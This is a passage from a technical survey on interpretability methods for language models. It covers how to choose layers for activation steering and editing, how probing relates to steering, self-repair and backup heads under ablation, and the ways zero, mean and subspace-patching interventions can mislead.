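A selector that scores single layers may misjudge them in combination, because steering one layer changes the activations at all later ones. To allow for this, *TopoSteer* tried a sequential procedure that steers the top-scoring layer, collects new activations from the steered model, and rebuilds the vectors and scores before choosing the next layer. This helped in some cases and hurt in others. With three layers on Llama-3B, the standard version fell from 80.49% to 78.13%, and LayerNavigator hardly changed. Adding layers didn't always help either. On Qwen-3B, the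 standard version with two or three layers did worse than no steering, with or without the sequential procedure.

In the medium and large models that Le and Le tested, rebuilding the vectors from reworded examples made two of the steering methods partly robust to rewording, but LayerNavigator also consistently failed to find the layer where the rebuilt vectors worked best. Thai Le co-wrote both this study and *TopoSteer*, which proposes a competing method, so much of the evidence against LayerNavigator comes from overlapping groups.

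An ordinary sweep is safer for choosing a single layer with a next-token measure, since it tests the effect directly. A selector makes more sense for proposing a handful of layer sets, or a few layers to test by scoring the model's written responses. The analyst should then steer at those layers and at a few random ones, to check whether the selector's choices do better.

### Choosing a different layer for each input

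All of these selectors choose one layer, or one set of layers, for a whole task. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) argue in *Where to Steer* that the best layer depends on the prompt. For example, a positive film review might draw on concepts such as acting, and a positive restaurant review on concepts such as flavour, which a model may represent at different layers. They also construct a tiny network with four possible inputs and prove that two of the inputs need steering at layer 1 and the other two at layer 2.

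To measure the variation in real models, they used 13 multiple-choice datasets and a score called steerability. For each prompt, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 (including 0) and recorded the log-probability of the intended answer minus that of the other answer. Steerability is the slope of the best-fit line through those seven values. A slope of 1.5 means each unit of strength raises the log-odds of the intended answer by 1.5.

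Using the best layer for each prompt instead of the best fixed layer raised average steerability by 55% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The best layer for a prompt was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 layers in Qwen. The steerability gains are an upper limit, because they come from steering each prompt at every layer and keeping the best result.

Their selector, W2S, tries to predict the best layer from the prompt's text.

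1. For each training prompt, steer at every layer and record which one gives the highest steerability.
2. Turn the prompt into a vector with a separate text-embedding model.
3. Train a small neural network to predict the recorded layer from that vector.
4. For a new prompt, compute its embedding, predict a layer, and steer there.

W2S still needs a sweep for every training prompt. With 400 training prompts, 32 layers and six nonzero strengths, that is about 77,000 forward passes per behaviour. Gadgil and colleagues point out that choosing a fixed layer also takes a sweep, and they used the same data for both. However, an analyst who wants only a fixed layer could manage with far fewer prompts.

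| Model and steering method | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, W2S | Prompts moved the right way, fixed layer | Prompts moved the right way, W2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, mean-difference vector | 1.26 | 1.50 | 75% | 85% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, vector predicted for each prompt | 2.10 | 2.36 | 90% | 92% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, mean-difference vector | 1.49 | 1.68 | 83% | 85% |
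| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, vector predicted for each prompt | 1.89 | 2.07 | 88% | 92% |

For mean-difference vectors, W2S raised steerability by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen, roughly a third and a seventh of the respective upper limits. Gadgil and colleagues describe the layer predictions as only moderately accurate and suggest that a layer close to the best one is often good enough. In Llama, changing the vector to suit the prompt helped much more than changing the layer, so an analyst with time for only one should probably change the vector.

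The gains persisted when extra text in the prompt encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, though W2S was trained only on the original prompts. In Qwen, with a mean-difference vector and user text that discouraged the behaviour, average steerability was 0.94 with the fixed layer and 1.15 with W2S. On a few behaviours, steering at the fixed layer moved the model the wrong way on average, and W2S reversed this. W2S also did better in tests on Qwen3-32B, a newer model with 64 layers.

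Results on longer answers were less consistent. For these, Gadgil and colleagues compared the summed log-probabilities of a desirable and an undesirable response. On a safety dataset, average steerability in Llama with a mean-difference vector rose from −0.05 to 0.86. The share of prompts that moved the right way rose only from 48% to 56%, so much of the gain came from large changes on some prompts. On truthfulness in Qwen, W2S did slightly worse than the fixed layer when combined with a vector predicted for each prompt, though the confidence intervals overlapped.

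*TopoSteer* ran W2S-Multi, a related method by Nelwan and Wicaksono that chooses several layers for each prompt, on its own five models and six tasks. W2S-Multi averaged 81.25% and the standard version of TopoSteer 78.90%. The full evaluation took 15.9 minutes for W2S-Multi and 8.4 for TopoSteer, and W2S-Multi's text had slightly higher perplexity (14.5 against 13.8). At this scale, the 2.35-point gain is worth the extra seven or eight minutes. The unit-length version of TopoSteer matched W2S-Multi, averaging 81.5% without any trial steering, but an analyst working only from stored activations could not have known which version to use.

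## Whether the layer that holds information is the layer to change

Some methods intervene on a layer because it holds the relevant information. ROME chooses the middle layers for this reason, as do steering methods that choose the layer where a classifier recognises the behaviour best. Researchers also defend claims about where information is held by changing that layer and observing that the behaviour changes. But success at one layer doesn't show that other layers would have worked less well. To find out, researchers have to test many layers and compare where the information is held with where a change works.

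### Tracing and editing the same facts

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared where individual facts are stored with where to edit them in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They used 652 facts that the model knew, such as "Paris is located in France", and paired each with a false ending for an edit to insert. Editing methods normally change GPT-J between layers 4 and 9, but causal tracing placed many of these facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

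1. Trace each fact through the MLP blocks, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. For each layer, record the largest share of the lost probability that restoring any token position recovers.
2. Edit each fact with ROME, separately at nine layers between 1 and 28.
3. Score each edit by how far it raises the probability $p$ of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

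4. Fit regressions that predict the score from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect at that layer, or from both.

If facts were easiest to change at the layers where tracing finds the strongest effect, the tracing effect would help predict the score. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in each score that the regression explains. The paraphrase score measures whether the edit still holds when the prompt is reworded, and the neighbourhood score measures whether facts about similar subjects stay the same.

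| Score | Layer only | Tracing effect only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| Paraphrase | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.015 |

Together, the choice of layer and the tracing effect explained 0.1 percentage points more of the variance in rewrite score than the choice of layer alone. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

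The rewrite result is less striking than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. Most of the 94.7% therefore probably reflects the difference between layer 28 and the rest. Edits do worse there because no later attention head can carry the change from the subject to the end of the prompt. Scores hardly varied among the other eight layers, so tracing had little variation to predict.

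The paraphrase score is a better test than the rewrite score because it varies more. Tracing still added only 2.4 percentage points for the paraphrase score, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the rewrite scores being near their maximum.

Hase and colleagues considered whether the facts were too spread out across layers for location to matter. They repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing added 0.2 points. The results were similar when they replaced causal tracing with zero ablation, ROME with other editing methods, and GPT-J with GPT-2 XL.

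Further experiments used editing tasks that resembled causal tracing more closely. Some edits erased or strengthened the true fact instead of inserting a false one. In the closest match, the edit had to make the model give the right answer while noise hid the subject, as in causal tracing. For this task, adding the tracing results raised the explained variation in the rewrite score from 63.4% to 66.6%, the largest gain in any of the 20 combinations of task and editing method. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

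Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing finds where the model's activations carry a fact during a run, whereas editing requires a place where new weights can change the answer. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates at others, so an edit could store a fact in many layers even though the model stores it in only some. They acknowledge, however, that later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, so one would expect it to matter where the new information enters.

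ROME's procedure may partly resolve the difficulty. It searches for a block output that leads the model to the false answer, so it can adapt to later layers.

Tracing is still useful for editing because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. The best layer also depends on what else the edit should preserve. Hase and colleagues measured whether the model could still predict its own earlier descriptions of the subject, and later layers generally did better on this measure. Including it in the overall average reduced the differences between layers and moved the best region slightly towards the middle.

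### Averages over many facts

Park and Jo compared editing success with tracing effects in LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, the masked diffusion models in which they had traced facts. They moved a four-layer editing window through each network and edited 500 facts at each position with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads a change over several layers. Across windows, the rank correlation between the success rate and the average tracing effect was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

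The rank correlation in Dream was low (0.33) because tracing effects fell after the early-to-middle layers, while edits continued to work well over a much wider range. Unreliable tracing can't explain the low value, since setting the MLP outputs to zero ranked the layers almost the same way (a correlation of 0.98). Nor does the low value mean that tracing pointed to a bad place to edit, because a rank correlation gives weight to small differences between windows that all work. The best window for editing, layers 4 to 7, was still in the early-to-middle part of the network.

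These results are compatible with those from GPT-J. Layers with strong tracing effects on average may also be good layers to edit on average, even though the tracing result for one fact doesn't predict where to edit that fact. An average tracing plot can therefore suggest a range of layers to try in a new model, but it gives no reason to choose a different layer for each fact.

Park and Jo chose their final layers by testing edits directly, and their other results support that decision. Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, yet the best windows were layers 4 to 7 in Dream and 7 to 10 in Qwen. In a smaller diffusion model, DiffuGPT-m, the strongest tracing effect was at the first token of the subject. Edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last token.

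### Probing and steering at each layer

For steering, the usual evidence that a layer holds information comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on stored activations. It multiplies the activation $h$ by a learned vector $w$, adds a constant, and predicts that a concept is present if the result is positive:

$$s = w\cdot h + b$$

A probe's accuracy on new examples shows how easily a concept can be read from the layer it was trained on. Probing every layer takes little computation because the analyst doesn't have to change or steer the model.

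*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared probing and steering of emotions in three models that accept text, audio and images. At each layer, the researchers built a vector from the average difference between emotional and neutral examples and scaled it to 12% of the residual stream's norm. A separate classifier scored how strongly the generated text expressed the emotion. The sweep over Qwen2.5-Omni's 28 layers used 16,800 generated responses.

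| Model | Best probing layer (fraction of depth) | Best steering layer (fraction of depth) | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

In the three models, the best layer for probing was 7 to 10 layers away from the best layer for steering. Before comparing the probing and steering curves, Wang and colleagues had decided to count them as separate if their peaks were at least five layers apart or their correlation was below 0.30. All three models met only the first criterion. Layers that were good for probing also tended to be better for steering, but the best layer for probing was a poor choice for steering.

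The Qwen accuracy comes from probes trained on audio or images and tested on text, so layer 27 is where emotion is easiest to read across different kinds of input. A probe trained and tested on text alone might do best at a different layer.

Wang and colleagues report that steering in the middle-to-late layers was 26 times as effective as steering at the best probing layer, but this compares four layers steered together with one. For joy in Qwen, steering layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised the classifier's score by 0.549, while steering layer 18 alone raised it by 0.152 and steering layer 27, the best probing layer, raised it by 0.021. Comparing the two single layers is fairer and gives a ratio of about 7. Even that ratio is imprecise, because the interval for each layer's effect included zero. The more secure finding is that the joy vector at layer 27 did no better than a random vector,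 which raised the score by 0.019.

They also describe the best steering depth as an architectural invariant, because it fell between 0.48 and 0.74 in all three models. If the best layer were equally likely to be anywhere in the network, the best layers of three models would fall within a span this narrow about one time in six. In MiniCPM, steering four layers towards joy had no clear effect (0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.122), so the best depth found for that model may not mean much. Panickssery and colleagues' best layer in Llama 2 7B, at a fractional depth of 0.42, is just below this range. The middle of the network is a sensible place to start a sweep, but this evidence is too weak to justify skipping the sweep.

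In speech recognition, the relation between probe accuracy and the effect of steering varies even more. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, studied three speech recognisers that make more mistakes for some groups of speakers than for others. For recordings from a group with more errors, they steered the activations towards the average for a group with fewer, or along a probe's direction between the two groups. They compared each layer's probe accuracy with the largest reduction in word errors from steering at that layer, at any tested strength.

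In Whisper-medium, with vectors for the speaker's sex, the rank correlation was 0.004 for average differences and −0.29 for probe directions. The best probing layer was 9 and the best steering layer was 23. In HuBERT-large, with vectors for age, the correlation was 0.64, the best probing layer was 13 and the best steering layer was 12. On a second dataset, the correlation was 0.51 for HuBERT's probe directions for age.

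However, steering hardly helped recognition. None of the 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues selected for a closer test reduced the error rate by as much as 0.7 percentage points. When the true effects are this small, noise can largely determine which layer ranks highest, so a correlation near zero is weak evidence that probing and steering depend on different layers. The positive correlations in HuBERT are harder to attribute to noise, but they come from one model and one attribute.

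### When probing does find a good layer

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B towards responses that people prefer, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a small number of active features. They tried different layers and looked for a good balance between performance on preference data and the number of features changed. Linear probing, which needed less computation, supported the same choice of layer.

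Probing is a better guide to the choice of layer here than in ordinary steering. Ferrao and colleagues trained a small adapter that takes the activation at the chosen layer as input and selects which features to change. The layer therefore has to contain readable information about the response as well as being a good place to intervene. Ordinary steering adds a fixed vector, so the layer needs only the second property.

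Hundia and colleagues' result with fixed vectors also favours choosing a layer by how well it separates the two classes, although the comparison in *TopoSteer* is evidence against doing so. Together with HuBERT, these cases show that probing doesn't always choose bad layers, but they don't let us predict the models or behaviours for which it will choose a good one.

### Detecting a concept and changing it along different directions

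Even within one layer, the best direction for a probe may be a poor direction for steering. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $h = (c+n,\ n)$, where $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if absent, and $n$ is unrelated variation. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers $c$ exactly, so the best probe direction is $(1,-1)$. The difference between the class averages is $(2,0)$.

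Adding $(2,0)$ to an example without the concept changes $c$ from −1 to 1 and leaves $n$ unchanged. The probe's direction, $(1,-1)$, uses the second coordinate to cancel noise. Adding $(1,-1)$ to the example makes the same change to $c$ but also lowers $n$, which is unrelated to the concept, by 1.

Sadeghi and Becker found a similar pattern in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They built a series of directions ranging from the plain mean difference to one adjusted for the variation within each class, like the probe above. They measured how well each direction detected truthfulness or sentiment, and how well it steered when its side effect on neutral text was held fixed. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering were at least as close to the mean difference as the best directions for detection.

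If an analyst uses each layer's probe weights as its steering vector, a weak effect could come from the direction rather than the layer, which complicates comparisons between layers. Repeating the sweep with mean-difference vectors would show whether the layer was the cause.

### Why a readable layer may be the wrong one

There are at least three reasons why steering can fail at a layer where a probe succeeds. The network may not use the information the probe detects, may have already used it in earlier layers, or may have too few layers left for the change to spread.

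A probe can use any pattern that separates its training examples, even one that the rest of the network does not use. To check for this, Bourrel and colleagues applied probes after the layer they had steered. When they steered Whisper on recordings of male speakers, the share that the next layer's probe classified as female rose from 6% to 99.87%. At the last layer of the encoder, the part that processes the sound, the share was still 97%, compared with 5% without steering. The error rate fell by only 0.24 percentage points, which suggests that word recognition hardly depended on the steered direction.

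In Wav2Vec2, the share made the same initial jump, from 8% to 99.87%, but by the last layer it was about 40% with or without steering. The estimated error rate rose by 0.12 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The later probes distinguish this failure from the other one, because they show that later layers had largely removed the shift. The lack of improvement therefore doesn't show that a lasting shift would have had no effect.

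A model may use information at an earlier layer than the one where a probe reads it most accurately. Suppose the tone of a prompt affects what the model writes next through attention heads in layer 16. Later layers may keep adding information about tone, so probe accuracy might rise until layer 27, but a change at layer 27 would come too late to affect those heads. This explanation fits the results of Panickssery and colleagues, who inserted one fixed vector at different layers of Llama 2 7B and saw its effect drop around layer 17.

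A change made at a very late layer affects the output almost entirely through its direct effect on the logits, because few layers remain to process it. Wang and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind for their steering results in Qwen. They used the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix to show which tokens already score highly. Across 90 combinations of prompt and emotion, the word for the target emotion typically entered the top 50 tokens at layer 23. Probe accuracy reached 95% of its maximum at layer 20, and they placed the steering peak at layer 19. They conclude that steering works best when the emotion is already well represented but before the choice of word is fixed.

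The order of these events is less certain than it sounds. In the same study, steering peaks at layer 18 with a weaker push, but a stronger push moves the peak to layer 20, the same layer where the probe levels off. The logit lens also shows only when a word becomes likely, not whether the output could still be changed. A vector pointing towards the unembedding vectors of joyful words would raise their logits even at layer 27, so the vector that Wang and colleagues used may have failed there only because it pointed in a different direction.

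They also propose a formula that combines readability with the number of layers left:

$$\text{effect}(l) \propto \max(0,\ a_l - \theta)\times\max(0,\ l_{\max} - l - \tau)$$

Here $a_l$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $l$, $l_{\max}$ is the index of the last layer, and $\theta$ and $\tau$ are thresholds. With the values fitted for Qwen, $\theta = 0.54$ and $\tau = 0$, hypothetical accuracies of 0.60 at layer 15, 0.70 at layer 20 and 0.72 at layer 26 would give scores of 0.72, 1.12 and 0.18. Layer 20 scores highest because the probe is almost as accurate there as at layer 26, and more layers follow it.

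The formula predicted the steering peak exactly in Qwen and to within one layer in Phi-4. This is weak support, because two thresholds were chosen for each model to match one peak. In MiniCPM, the formula predicted layer 10, but the steering peak was at layer 19, after the best probing layer. No choice of thresholds could have corrected this. After the best probing layer, accuracy is lower and fewer layers remain, so neither factor in the formula can be larger than it was at that layer, and the formula can't predict a later steering peak.

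Several experiments would help separate the three explanations.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The network doesn't use the information | Steer at every layer, and apply probes after each one | The shift persists to the end, but the output hardly changes wherever the analyst steers |
| The network has already used it | Insert one vector at successive layers with equal relative strength, then let the change reach only one later component at a time | The effect drops just after particular components, while probe accuracy stays high |
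| The change comes too late to spread | Separate the direct effect on the logits from the effect through later layers, and try a vector aligned with the target words | The original vector has little direct effect at the late layer, but the aligned vector works there |

In Qwen, steering towards joy worked at earlier layers, so the network uses something along that direction. This leaves the other two explanations for the failure at layer 27, and both may be true.

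### What a probe is still good for

A probe, like the threshold of Vogels and colleagues, can help rule out layers that don't separate the two classes, if the analyst tests it on new examples. The analyst should still keep a wide range of layers as candidates, because a linear probe misses information stored in a more complicated form, and the best steering layer in MiniCPM was nine layers after the best probing layer.

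Small differences in probe accuracy are a poor basis for choosing between the layers that remain. Sadeghi and Becker probed ten depths in each of their models and measured how often a positive example scored higher than a negative one. Averaged over three concepts, the result for a layer 44% of the way through the network was within 0.004 of the best of the ten in every model. When the results are this close, which layer comes out on top is nearly arbitrary, and a few steering tests spread over the readable layers are more informative.

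Probes can also determine when to steer, rather than where. Sadeghi and Becker trained one to flag questions for which the model was unlikely to reach a right answer, and steered the model towards "I don't know" only on those questions. They aimed to keep at least 80% of the extra abstentions on uncertain wrong answers and no more than half of the needless abstentions on questions the model had answered correctly. The probe protected correct answers, but only Qwen met both criteria.

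## Checking that a measured effect means what it seems to mean

An intervention can look weak because later layers compensate for it. It can also look strong because it puts the network into a state that ordinary inputs never produce, or because almost any change of the same size would have had the same effect. An analyst can usually check for each of these problems with a few extra runs.

### Self-repair

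Ablating a component removes what it adds directly to the logits (the direct effect) and may also break later components that rely on it. The total effect can still be smaller than the direct effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared the two at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts and replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts. The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers.

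They traced the gap to changes in later layers. In their examples, ablating an attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the model's top answer, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks normally lowered the top answer's logit, but they lowered it less after an attention layer that promoted the answer was ablated. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If an attention layer there directly added 2 to the answer's logit, ablating it would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

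Earlier researchers had suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random. Dropout can't be the only cause, because this model was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the compensation for single attention heads as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

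where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, ablating it changes the direct effect by about −0.5. If the logit then falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

They ran this on a million tokens of ordinary text in Pythia-1B and repeated it on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the right token's logit rose after the ablation. So an analyst can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every ablation effect by a fixed factor.

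A total effect well below the direct effect is a sign of compensation. The direct effect takes little extra work to compute, since it is the component's output multiplied by the answer's column of the unembedding matrix, with the normalisation held at its original value. The comparison is useful mainly for later components. Early components have almost no direct effect, so a large total effect from one of them doesn't rule out compensation.

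### Finding backup components

A backup component may have no measurable effect until another component fails. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed three name-mover heads from GPT-2 small. The model's preference for the right name in the two-name task changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

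To find such backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a set $S$ of heads already known to matter. They rank each head $u$ by how much its effect grows:

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated alone})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the logits, with each token weighted by its original probability. Suppose either of two heads can supply the answer. Ablating the second has no effect while the first is working and a large effect once the first has been ablated, so the second head's growth is high. Ablating an irrelevant head has no effect in either case. Ablating a head that matters independently has the same effect in both cases, so its growth is zero.

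On the two-name task, this ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for chance. To check that the method wasn't just detecting heads that matter in any damaged model, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads. They kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and how far they shifted the output. Removing these sets first, instead of the name movers, lowered the figure to 40%, so the result depended on which heads were removed.

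The method takes about two runs per head for each prompt, which is practical even for fairly large models, but the analyst must already have found the main components.

### What causes the compensation

Some self-repair happens without any later component responding. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and every remaining contribution to the logits grows. For a head with nothing but normalisation after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

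$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and ablating the head shrinks the normalisation divisor from $S$ to $S'$ with $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

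In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found a much smaller share, at most 4.5%, when four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right verdict. They gradually weakened the signal in these neurons and measured how 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the verdict. The contributions of 68 changed reliably with the signal. Of those, 52 opposed the signal, and their contributions shifted towards the right verdict as the signal weakened.

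The contributions changed almost linearly with signal strength. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two strengths in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. The contribution of a component that switches on only after a failure would stay flat and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these directions are permanent counterweights, and that an ablation only releases opposition that was already there. They chose the 81 directions for having weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical of the network.

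*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) partly supports this account. It reports an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text, one at a time from Pythia-410M. Other heads that had been suppressing the copied answer did so less and less, and had almost stopped by the tenth removal. But backup heads also contributed more. Cutting only the direct input from the retrieval heads to the backup heads didn't reproduce this increase, which suggests that the backup heads respond to changes reaching them through other components. Both weaker suppression and larger contributions from backup heads probably help compensate for the removed heads.

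How to read the numbers depends on why the ablation effect and the direct effect differ. If a head adds 2 to a logit and a counterweight subtracts 1.4 in response, the head's net contribution in the intact model is 0.6. Ablation correctly measures how much the output depends on the head, and the direct effect correctly measures how much the head itself writes. If the difference instead comes from a dormant backup that activates only when the head is ablated, the head contributes the full 2 in the intact model, and ablation underestimates what it normally does.

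### Steering that fades

Later layers may also undo a steering vector. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward rating stories as happier, using the weights of a linear probe as the steering vector, and tracked the change with probes at later layers. When they steered at layer 8 alone, the shift disappeared within a few layers and the model's ratings didn't change. When they steered layers 7 to 14 together, the shift lasted to the output. They attribute the fading to self-repair.

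Other explanations also fit. Steering at eight layers adds a vector eight times, so the effect may have lasted because it was larger. Mean-difference vectors worked at a single layer in the same model, so the fading must depend on the vector's direction as well as the layer. The probes at later layers also read different directions from the probe at layer 8, so they could miss a vector that is still in the residual stream.

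An analyst can separate the last explanation from real cancellation by tracking the added vector itself. If $h_l$ and $h_l'$ are the residual streams at layer $l$ without and with steering, the share of the push that remains is

$$\rho_l = \frac{(h_l' - h_l)\cdot v}{\alpha\, v\cdot v}$$

$\rho_l$ is 1 immediately after the intervention. Because each layer only adds to the stream, $\rho_l$ stays at 1 unless the intervention changes what later layers add along $v$. If it falls towards 0, later layers are cancelling the added vector. If it stays near 1 while the probe readings fall, the vector is still there and the probes are measuring something else.

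Layers may cancel each other's output even without an intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's addition tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with a typical cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Phi didn't show this pattern. When the researchers doubled one layer's addition in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed a layer's addition, the next layer's addition instead pointed partly in the same direction as the removed one, most clearly in the earlier layers.

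In a linear approximation, the next layer's correction cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why steering sometimes needs very large strengths, but they didn't test that explanation. If they are right, two vectors of equal length at the same layer could have very different effects, and $\rho$ would show the difference one layer later.

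### Activations that the network never produces

Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 11 on true statements and 9 on false ones. The difference of 2 distinguishes true statements from false ones, and the average of 10 acts as a constant that later layers were trained with. Setting the neuron to zero removes both, and the resulting damage may come almost entirely from removing the constant.

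Ahmad and colleagues put different ablations on one scale to show this. If a neuron has activation $a$ on a prompt and $a'$ on its partner from the opposite class, with midpoint $m$, then setting it to $v$ corresponds to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v-m)}{a-a'}$$

The original activation has a dose of 1, the partner's activation has a dose of −1, and the midpoint, which favours neither class, has a dose of 0. For a true statement in the example, $\lambda = v - 10$, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −10. Any later component that reads the neuron linearly then receives a signal for "false" ten times as strong as a real false statement produces. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 if the two classes are equally common, but not if most of the prompts are true statements. Ahmad and colleagues claim their straight-line result only for doses between −1 and 1, because the response levels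 off beyond that range.

Zero ablation can distort the normalisation too. Rushing and Nanda studied a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only normalisation could produce self-repair. Zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had contributed positively to it. In the numerical example above, this happens if $S/S'$ is 1.05, because the logit then rises by $0.75 - 0.525 = 0.225$. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the head had reduced the logit.

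Mean ablation can fail in a different way. Suppose a neuron is at 0 on 90% of prompts and at 10 on the rest, and a later component switches on whenever the neuron exceeds 0.5. The neuron's mean is 1, so mean ablation switches the later component on for every prompt, which is wrong for 90% of them. Setting the neuron to any constant below 0.5 would give the wrong result on only 10%.

Optimal ablation, the method of Li and Janson in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, searches for the constant that does the least damage:

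$$a^* = \arg\min_a \ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{loss}(x;\ \text{component set to } a)\big]$$

In the last example the optimal constant would be below 0.5, and for the neuron that varies between 9 and 11 it would probably be near 10. Zero and the mean are both constants, so on the prompts used for the search, the optimal constant can't do more damage than either. Any remaining damage is better evidence that the component carried information specific to each prompt.

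Optimal ablation doesn't remove the problem of self-repair. The search depends on how later layers respond, so it may find a value that those layers compensate for especially well. The analyst also has to fit one constant per component, and should measure the damage on prompts that weren't used in the search.

A simple way to check any ablation is to repeat it with a different replacement value. If zeroing a component has a large effect but replacing its value with one from a matched prompt has almost none, the effect of zeroing probably didn't come from removing the information that differs between the prompts. As with noise and replaced tokens, agreement between the methods is more convincing than a large effect under only one.

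### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

Patching a single direction can change the output even when the patched component plays no part in the task. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda explain how. Suppose a component's activation is $(1, 0)$ on the Eiffel Tower prompt and $(-1, 0)$ on the Colosseum prompt. Later layers read only the second coordinate, which is 0 on both prompts, so the component does not affect the answer.

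The first coordinate is disconnected, because it varies with the landmark but nothing reads it. The second is dormant, because it could change the output but never varies. Now let the analyst patch from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run along the diagonal, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations have components of $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patch adds

$$\sqrt{2}\,v = (1,1)$$

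and the activation becomes $(0, 1)$.

| Patch into the Colosseum run | New activation | What later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Along the first coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along the second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along the diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the diagonal patch has an effect. It uses the variation in the disconnected coordinate to push the dormant coordinate to a value that neither prompt produces. Checking the activation's length wouldn't reveal the problem, because the patched vector has length 1, like both originals.

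The neurons of an MLP block are a likely place for this to happen. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per block, but the block's second matrix maps their activations to a 768-dimensional vector. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activations therefore have no effect on anything later. A search for the direction with the largest effect can combine one of these dimensions with a dormant direction.

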